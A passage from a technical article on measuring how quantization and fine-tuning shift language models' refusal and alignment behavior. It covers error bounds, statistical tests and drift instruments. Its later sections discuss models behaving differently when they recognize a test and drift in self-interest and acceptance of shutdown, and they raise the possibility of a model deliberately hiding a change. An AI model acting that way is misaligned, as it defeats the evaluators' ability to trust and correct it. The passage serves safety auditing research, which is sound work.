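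In return, GPTQ has a much tighter bound on the error in the layer's output. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for inputs of size 1 and a rounding grid with enough range, the root-mean-square of this error over the calibration data is at most about half a step times the square root of the number of inputs. For the 4,096-input layer, that bound is 0.32, compared with 20.5 for nearest rounding. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent.

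The limit applies only to the average error over the calibration data, and Zhang and colleagues give examples in which the entire error falls on one piece of that data. Errors on other inputs can be larger. Suppose an unusual prompt gives the two inputs in the small example values of 1 and −1. The errors from nearest rounding, −0.004 and −0.004, then cancel exactly, while those from GPTQ, −0.004 and +0.006, change the output by −0.010. If the calibration data contain no harmful requests, GPTQ may likewise cause larger errors than nearest rounding on the inputs that refusal depends on.

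### Guarantees for new text

George and Saab (2026) extended the guarantees to inputs outside the calibration data in *Generalization behavior of OPTQ and the role of regularization* (OPTQ is another name for GPTQ). Their results depend on a setting, λ, that penalizes large changes to the weights. With λ at zero, GPTQ uses every correlation in the calibration data, including accidental ones that arise because the sample is small. GPTQ becomes nearest rounding when λ is very large.

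Their first bound covers new inputs from the same source as the calibration data. With probability at least 1 − ε, the average squared output error on such inputs is at most a fixed multiple of the error on the calibration data plus a penalty for the size of the weight changes. The bound requires

λ > 2R² ln(N/ε)

where R is the greatest possible length of an input vector. In the 4,096-input layer, R² is 4,096, so 99% confidence requires a λ of about 106,000. The usual default sets λ to 1% of the average squared size of the inputs, summed over the calibration tokens, which here is 0.01 per token. The guarantee would therefore need more than ten million tokens, and the theorem also assumes independent samples, which neighboring tokens in a text are not.

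A larger λ meets the condition with less data but weakens the compensation between weights. George and Saab recommend a new formula for λ, which avoided the large errors that older settings caused with small samples. They tested it on artificial data with 64 inputs, not on a language model.

The second bound applies to any input, even a single harmful prompt unlike the calibration data, but it requires a version of GPTQ that uses stochastic rounding. In the 4,096-input layer, it limits the root-mean-square error over many random roundings to about 3.2 with the default λ, and to about 0.45 with a λ 100 times larger. Standard GPTQ rounds to the nearest value, so the bound doesn't cover the builds that people usually download.

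Both results concern one layer. They limit how far its output moves but not whether it moves toward refusal or compliance.

### What bias correction and rotations remove

D²Quant uses *bias correction*, which subtracts the average error in a layer's output. This average is Ex̄, where E is the matrix of rounding errors and x̄ is the layer's average input over some sample text.

The correction removes the average shift on the sample text, but other text can have a different average input. If harmful requests have the average input x̄ₕ, a shift of E(x̄ₕ − x̄) remains on them. The refusal direction is also a difference between such averages, so bias correction based on ordinary text can leave a consistent error on harmful requests.

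*Rotations* deal with outlier channels by spreading their extreme values over many channels. The tool rotates the layer's input and applies the inverse rotation to the weights, which leaves the layer's output unchanged in exact arithmetic.

Federici, van Breugel and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Quantization Error*, analyzed what such transformations achieve. They used the *signal-to-quantization-noise ratio*, the average squared length of a layer's output divided by the average squared length of its error. For weights rounded to b bits, they found that

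ratio ≈ 12 (2ᵇ − 1)² × concentration × alignment

Concentration is the squared length of the weight rows divided by their squared range, so outliers reduce it. Alignment is the average squared length of the output divided by the product of the weight matrix's squared norm and the average squared length of the input. Alignment is high when the weights and the inputs vary along the same directions. Each extra bit multiplies the signal-to-quantization-noise ratio by about four.

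Rotations improve concentration but can't change alignment. Federici and colleagues designed a transformation that improves both. In Qwen3-8B, it gave 4-bit weights and activations a higher ratio than 6-bit ones in all but one type of layer.

The formula gives an estimate rather than a bound. It assumes that rounding errors are unrelated to each other, as the typical error of 0.18 does, and that few values fall outside the grid. It was accurate for the great majority of layers that Federici and colleagues checked. The exception in Llama-3.2-1B was a layer where the huge activations of the start-of-text token dominated the average.

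The ratio also doesn't depend on the direction of the error. With a ratio of 100, the error is typically a tenth as long as the output. If the error is spread evenly over 4,096 output directions, its component along any one of them is typically 1/640 of the output's length. If the whole error lay along the refusal direction, that component would be 64 times as large, but the ratio would still be 100.

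### Certificates that follow the error further

Some researchers have tried to guarantee more than a layer's average error. *WitCert* (2026), which deals with rounding of the KV cache, describes a proposed certificate that was invalid because it limited the size of each attention score's error but not its sign. The mistake is easy to make because attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same error to every score changes nothing. But errors with the same limit can still differ. Suppose that two tokens have equal scores and each score can be off by up to 0.2. If both rise by 0.2, attention stays at 50% each. If one rises by 0.2 and the other falls by 0.2, it becomes 60% and 40%.

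A program can put a valid limit on attention errors if it calculates the limit as it runs. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) presents a system that does this for any prompt. The system starts from the half-step limit on the error in each stored number and calculates how far each attention output could have moved. If the possible error is too large, it can recompute the output from the 16-bit originals, which it keeps in main memory. But each limit covers one attention head at one step, and Calver does not claim a guarantee for the model's final output.

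In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) do give a guarantee about the model's predictions, but only for changes to a few weights. They looked for weights in the final matrix whose largest possible effects add up to less than the margin on every text in a fixed set. Any combination of the permitted changes to those weights therefore leaves the predictions on those texts unchanged.

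In OLMoE-1B-7B, they found 27,550 such weights, whose signs could be reversed in any combination. They then tested the set on 8,192 new passages from the same source. With an 8-bit KV cache, the chance that some combination would change a prediction was at most 0.217%, with about 98% confidence. This worst-case guarantee about behavior is possible because the method picks weights with little influence and leaves the other seven billion alone, whereas quantization changes nearly all the weights.

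The most practical guarantee covers a model's decisions rather than its weights. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, compared quantized models with their originals on a sample of yes-or-no decisions about medical records. They used this sample to find a margin above which the two versions should disagree at most 5% of the time. The quantized model handles decisions above that margin, and the original handles the rest. Across 11 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, one 4-bit format could handle between 82% and 100% of decisions. The guarantee applies to new cases from the same population, not to every possible input.

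Even then, the overall limit hid a high error rate on one type of answer. When the 4-bit version of OpenBioLLM-70B rejected a claim, the original disagreed 17.4% of the time, though the overall disagreement rate was below 5%. Lazem and Teahan therefore set separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting. For three models, every rejection had to go to the original, in two cases because there were too few rejections to certify. Certifying a model's refusal behavior would likewise need separate limits for refused and answered requests.

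### The quantity that needs a limit

To first order, the change in a behavior score is g·e, where g is the score's gradient with respect to the weights and e is the vector of weight errors. A limit on the size of e must allow for the worst case, in which e points straight along g. In a model with eight billion weights, a random error typically has only about 1/89,000 of its length along any given direction, so the worst-case change is about 89,000 times larger than the typical change from a random error of the same size. A limit tight enough to rule out a shift in refusal would therefore reject almost every 4-bit build, including the harmless ones.

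A useful bound would limit the error's projection onto the directions that matter for refusal. This projection is not hard to calculate for a known build and prompt. Backpropagation gives g, and subtracting the original weights from the build's weights gives e. A quantization tool could choose its rounding to keep g·e close to zero for a list of prompts, because it has billions of rounding choices.

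It is hard to know which directions matter before anyone uses the model. Each prompt has its own gradient, and people who want to get around refusal write prompts that no developer has tested. The refusal direction might stand in for many of these gradients, but movement along it predicted compliance poorly in Kaya's 4-bit builds. The gradient also changes as the weights move, so a projection calculated at the original weights becomes less reliable as rounding gets coarser.

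Margins matter too, since a safe limit for one model could be too loose for another that has more weak refusals.

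## How to tell a directional shift from noise

No practical limit on weight errors rules out a shift in refusal, so the way to find out whether a build has shifted is to test it against its original. A sound comparison has six steps:

1. Give both models the same prompts, with the same software, chat format and decoding settings.
2. Count the prompts that changed toward compliance and the prompts that changed toward refusal.
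3. Test whether the split between the two counts is more lopsided than chance would produce.
4. Repeat the comparison with a change that should not matter, such as an 8-bit build or a restart of the server.
5. If the cause is in question, add matched errors to the original model and test those too.
6. Repeat the test on prompts that played no part in finding the shift.

The fifth step needs its own check. Before they trusted the reversed and shuffled versions, Masud and Shefa added the real rounding error, unchanged, to the original weights. This should reproduce the build's result.

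Retesting on new prompts matters because when one shift stands out among several candidates, part of its size is usually luck. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, Qwen3-4B's shift toward compliance looked about as large as Llama-3.2-3B's shift toward refusal, but only the Llama shift held up on 400 new prompts.

### Testing the split

The usual choice for the third step is McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt whose outcome stayed the same. If a build has no net effect, each changed prompt is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. With *a* changes toward compliance and *b* toward refusal, the test statistic is

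z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

Chance alone gives a z beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time. For the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B in Kaya's forced start, *a* was 68 and *b* was 33, so z was about 3.5. Chance alone would give a z at least that far from zero roughly once in 2,000 comparisons.

When few prompts change, a tester can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, but the exact test is too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In one example, 16 cancer patients gained a complete response after further treatment and 6 lost one. The exact test gives p = 0.053 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.035, so only the mid-p result falls below the usual 0.05 threshold. Across 9,595 combinations of sample size and probabilities, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged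 2.0%, well below the nominal 5%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

Using the same prompts for both models also makes the estimate more precise. For the Llama-3.2-3B shift on Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, the 95% interval was about ±3.9 points. With a different set of 400 prompts for each model, it would have been about ±6.8.

### How many prompts a test needs

The precision of a paired test depends on churn. If N is the number of prompts and the net shift is small, then

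95% interval ≈ ±1.96 × √(churn / N)

With 15% churn and 400 prompts, the interval is ±1.96 × √(0.15/400), or about ±3.8 points. Sixty prompts change in such a test, and a split of 38 to 22 between the two directions would be just significant. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points requires about 1,440 prompts, from 0.15 × (1.96/0.02)².

A test with an interval of ±2 points will still miss a true 2-point shift about half the time, because the estimate falls below the true value about that often. A shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time, where the standard error is √(churn/N) and N is the number of prompts. At 15% churn, that is 5.4 points with 400 prompts, and detecting a 2-point shift as reliably takes about 2,940 prompts.

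A result that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that a build is unchanged. To support that claim, a tester can choose the largest acceptable shift in advance and check whether the whole 90% interval lies within that limit. Kaya chose 5 points. In the forced start, the interval for the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B was −3.0 to +3.0 points with the judge's labels, which passes. With the smaller set of human labels, it was −9.1 to +10.7, which is too wide to show whether the shift is within 5 points.

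Repeated testing raises the false-alarm rate. A tester who runs a test at the 5% level ten times, adding a batch of prompts each time, will get at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a sequential test that keeps this rate below a chosen level no matter how often the tester checks. The tester also sets a tolerance so that differences too small to matter don't trigger an alarm.

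### Balanced flips and hidden shifts

A high flip count says nothing about direction. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* compared quantized builds of two models with their originals on 31,275 public questions. Both models choose one answer from a fixed list. These are two of the builds:

| Build | Changed answers | Got worse | Got better | One wrong answer for another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
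| 27-billion-parameter model, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 |
| 9-billion-parameter model, 8-bit (FP8) | 374 | 193 | 129 | 52 |

The 4-bit build changed well over twice as many answers as the 8-bit build, but its z is only 0.2, so there is no sign of a net loss. For the 8-bit build, z is 3.6, so its loss is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though accuracy fell by just 0.2 points.

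A net shift of zero can also hide opposite shifts in different groups. Suppose a bias test has 200 questions about each of two groups. For the first group, 20 answers become more biased and 5 less biased. For the second, 5 become more biased and 20 less. The total is 25 each way, so a test on the combined answers finds no shift, yet a split as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand. Hua and colleagues found real cases in which quantization worsened bias by up to 18.6% for some social groups and reduced it by up to 14.1% for others.

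Testing many groups brings back the problem of multiple tests. With 20 groups and no real effect, tests at the 5% level will flag one group on average. Holm's method, which Kaya used, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant after this adjustment. Hua and colleagues used a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It reduced the share of significant changes in bias scores from 17.8% to 11.4%.

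Averaging over several kinds of test can also hide a shift. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how often a model refuses harmful requests by averaging its refusal rates on seven benchmarks, so a rise on one benchmark can offset a fall on another.

### Changes that should not matter

A quantized build often runs in a different program from the original, on a different server, with requests grouped differently. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum and flip a close decision. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured how often this happens. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions flipped when one thing changed. A range covers two programs or two formats.

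| Change | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Different program, 16-bit | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Requests in groups of 8 instead of singly | 8 | 15 |
| Different low-level routine for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantization | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| 4-bit quantization | 139 | 84–136 |

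Every 4-bit build flipped clearly more decisions than any other source of change. The least disruptive 8-bit format flipped 21 and 25 decisions, hardly more than a restart of the 4-bit vLLM build did. Those flips were still real effects of quantization, because the 8-bit format ran in llama.cpp, where restarts flipped nothing. A tester therefore has to measure the noise for the particular build and program.

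One restart may not be enough to measure the noise between runs. On its third start, the 27B model's 4-bit vLLM build differed from the second run on only 4 decisions but from the first on 22. The researchers had expected each server to settle into one of two states at startup, but the third run didn't match either earlier run exactly.

The researchers also wrongly predicted that changing the program would flip at least as many decisions as 8-bit quantization. The two effects didn't simply add, because some of the flips canceled. In the 9B model, the 8-bit vLLM build differed on 51 decisions from a 16-bit version in vLLM, but on only 47 from the 16-bit reference, which ran in another program.

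These changes flipped answers without much net effect, which is reassuring for detecting a directional shift. On the full set of questions, moving the 16-bit 9B model to vLLM flipped 75 answers but changed accuracy by only 0.01 points. The net effect may be larger with longer replies or other hardware. The study cites earlier work in which the choice of program alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A difference that large could easily be mistaken for an effect of quantization.

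### An instrument for drift after fine-tuning

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the same method to fine-tuning. The method comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which checked its scoring on two samples from the same unmodified model before comparing altered versions. The earlier paper found that one 4-bit format, NF4, was equivalent to the original in general quality to within 0.3 rating points.

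The drift test uses 30 questions about whether the model would take resources or influence beyond what its task needs ("self-interest"), 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests. Each of the 60 questions has six paraphrases, and another language model labels every reply as aligned or not.

Kaplan checked for false alarms by having each version of a model answer everything twice. Both sets of answers came from the same version, so the true difference between them was zero and any measured difference was noise. The 95% interval excluded zero in three of 120 such comparisons, fewer than the about six expected by chance.

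Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so the 180 prompts are not independent observations. In some comparisons, this made the variance up to three times as large. Kaplan therefore calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. The scoring model accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the random sampling of replies. Adding questions would improve the test much more than using a better scoring model.

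To see what the test could detect, Kaplan trained rank-16 adapters on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The comparison model was trained on correct answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself, which can also weaken refusal. The table shows the change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points.

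| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Letting Qwen3.5-9B reason step by step before answering hid most of the drift. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the comparison model, so it would have passed an ordinary test. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30 points worse. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift at 75% from 21 points to 5, possibly because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed the model's direct answers. Reasoning also pushed every version toward the top of the scale, where scores can differ less.

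The test was less sensitive for other behaviors. With reasoning on, it could detect a self-interest drift of about 3 points 80% of the time. With reasoning off, or in Llama, the drift had to be 6.5 to 11 points to be detected that often, and for harmful requests it had to be 11 to 23 points. Readings of the unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which could affect the reasoning-on results because Kaplan ran many of those versions on a different server from the comparison model.

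An overall score can hide a shift in one kind of behavior. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, training on harmful advice lowered the combined score by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions, and the score on those fell by 12 points.

### Readings that might replace a behavior test

Generating and judging thousands of replies is expensive, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Measures of general quality don't work as a substitute for safety tests. Across Kadadekar's 51 versions of six models, each of the 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others.

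Kadadekar then built an index from the wording of refusals. It compares a build with its original on four features: how common the most frequent opening is, how many distinct openings there are, how evenly replies are spread among them, and how long the refusals are. The index rescales each change to between 0 and 1 and weights it by how closely it tracked the loss of refusals. Builds that refused less often tended to lose their stock opening and start their replies in more varied ways.

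With a cutoff of 0.10, the index sent all ten flagged builds to a full safety test and cleared 23 of the 45 altered versions. The best single feature, the number of distinct openings, caught nine of the ten. But Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same 45 versions, so the index would need to be recalibrated for another set of models. The index also requires replies from each build, and once a tester has those, labeling the refusals directly takes little more work.

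Four internal measures, which require access to a model's activations or weights, did worse when Kadadekar tried them on the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds and their originals. Neither the uncertainty of the first token nor the model's overall confidence separated the dangerous builds from the others. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this was true of safe and dangerous builds alike.

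The fourth measure was the cosine between each build's refusal direction and the original's. It stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. This can happen because the refusal direction is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't change if rounding moves both by the same amount. Suppose harmful requests average 1.0 along this direction and harmless ones 0, and the model refuses above 0.7. If a build lowers both averages by 0.4, the typical harmful request falls to 0.6 and the model answers it, but the cosine is still 1.

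Frozen probes avoid this problem because they measure where each request lies on the original model's scale. They need several hundred labeled requests for training and the activations from one pass per request, but no replies or judge. In Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, a probe read just before the reply tracked the loss of refusal within each model, but one read at the end of the request did not. Even in the original models, that second probe flagged only 27 to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources.

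*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for words instead of a direction. For each layer, it estimates how a change in the activations would typically affect the last layer, and uses this to find the 100 tokens that the current activations most favor for later output. It then counts how many are on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality. Its main score is the chance that a dangerous prompt has a higher count than a harmless prompt with alarming wording. The method needs the model's weights, a calibration on 100 ordinary texts for each build, and one pass per prompt.

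The score clearly reflected a large, deliberate change. Four ordinary chat models scored between 0.895 and 0.979, while a model with its refusal direction removed scored 0.593 and gave harmful replies to 90.4% of dangerous prompts. Eight-bit quantization changed the score by at most about 0.01.

The results at 4 bits are harder to interpret. Prosvirnin and colleagues combined the danger score with a similar one for words that signal willingness to help. The combined score fell in all three ordinary Qwen models, which they interpret as a loss of safety margin. But none of the three became more harmful in the tests of actual replies:

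| Model | Change in combined score | Harmful replies, 16-bit | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.088 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.052 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.044 | 6.7% | 5.4% |

The lower scores could still indicate a weakness that harder prompts would expose, but the study doesn't test this. Judging by the study's results, the score is a poor guide to which way quantization shifts a model's behavior.

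Readings along trait directions can move for harmless reasons. In Kaplan's fine-tuned Qwen models, the power-seeking reading rose steadily with the share of harmful answers, even where reasoning hid the change in behavior. But training on correct advice alone moved this reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the answers less aligned. Readings from two training runs that differed only in their random seed could also differ by up to about 20% of the full shift. A large movement therefore shows that a model has changed, but only a comparison with harmless training can show whether the change is bad.

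### Errors that look like a direction

A behavior test can also report a shift that isn't there. One cause is the judge. If it makes the same kinds of error on both models, the measured shift is

true shift × (share of harmful replies it catches − share of harmless replies it wrongly flags)

A judge that catches 60% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would turn a true 10-point rise in the rate of harmful replies into a measured rise of 5.5 points, so it would still show the correct direction. Kaplan similarly argues that a fixed judge's errors largely cancel when it compares two versions of a model.

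The judge's errors don't cancel if the altered model's writing style changes how often the judge is wrong. Suppose 20% of replies are harmful in both models, but the judge catches 80% of them in the original and only 60% in the altered model. The measured rate falls from 16% to 12%, although the true rate hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened with Qwen3-SafeRL-4B, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. An automated grader rated 34.5% of its replies harmful, compared with 4.8% for the base model. Prosvirnin and colleagues explain that this model typically says a request is illegal and then offers a safe alternative, and that the grader tends to mistake such replies for harmful help. A search for refusal phrases found no refusals in its replies.

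Scoring the same replies twice doesn't reveal such errors. Kaplan's classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time, but it recognized only 77% of the medical answers known to be harmful. Human labels are a better check. In Kaya's forced start, the judge and the human labels agreed on 78 to 90% of replies, depending on the model. After correcting for chance, agreement fell short of Kaya's preset standard for two of the three models, so Kaya gave priority to the human labels.

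Cutting replies short can also create a false directional shift. If a build writes a longer introduction before it complies, a length limit will remove more of the harmful content and make the build look safer. In Kaya's test, 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies reached the 128-token limit. The judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of replies that were cut off, compared with 12.9% of those that ended naturally. Kaya checked for this by tripling the limit. On a sample of 150 prompts, the Qwen2.5-3B shift was +4.0 points with the short limit and +6.0 with the long one, while the Llama-3.2-3B shift on jailbreak prompts stayed at −10.7. The limit therefore doesn't seem to have produced either shift.

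Reasoning models can run out of tokens before they answer. In the main tests, Kaplan discarded such attempts and asked again. The unmodified Qwen model almost never ran out, but the version trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of prompts, and the version trained only on harmful advice did on 40%. Discarding these attempts probably hid some of the drift, since the longest reasoning seemed to lead to worse answers. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the version trained on 75% harmful answers drifted by 4.4 points.

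Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognizes a test and 80% otherwise. If the original model recognizes 60% of the test prompts, it refuses 89% of all test prompts. If a new build recognizes 20%, it refuses 83%. The refusal rate on the test falls by 6 points, but both models would refuse 80% of harmful requests from real users. A change that made tests easier to recognize would make the build look safer than it is.

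Kaplan looked for signs that test recognition affected the results. Two judges rated the prompts' resemblance to a test at an average of 6 out of 7, but the most test-like questions didn't drift any more or less than the others. The unmodified Qwen model and its medical versions mentioned being tested in their reasoning on 11 to 15% of prompts. This rose to 75% when 100 harmful medical exchanges preceded each prompt, yet that condition produced no measurable drift. These checks make it less likely that test recognition explains Kaplan's results, but they can't rule out a model that deliberately hides a change. All the prompts came from test sets, with no real user questions for comparison.
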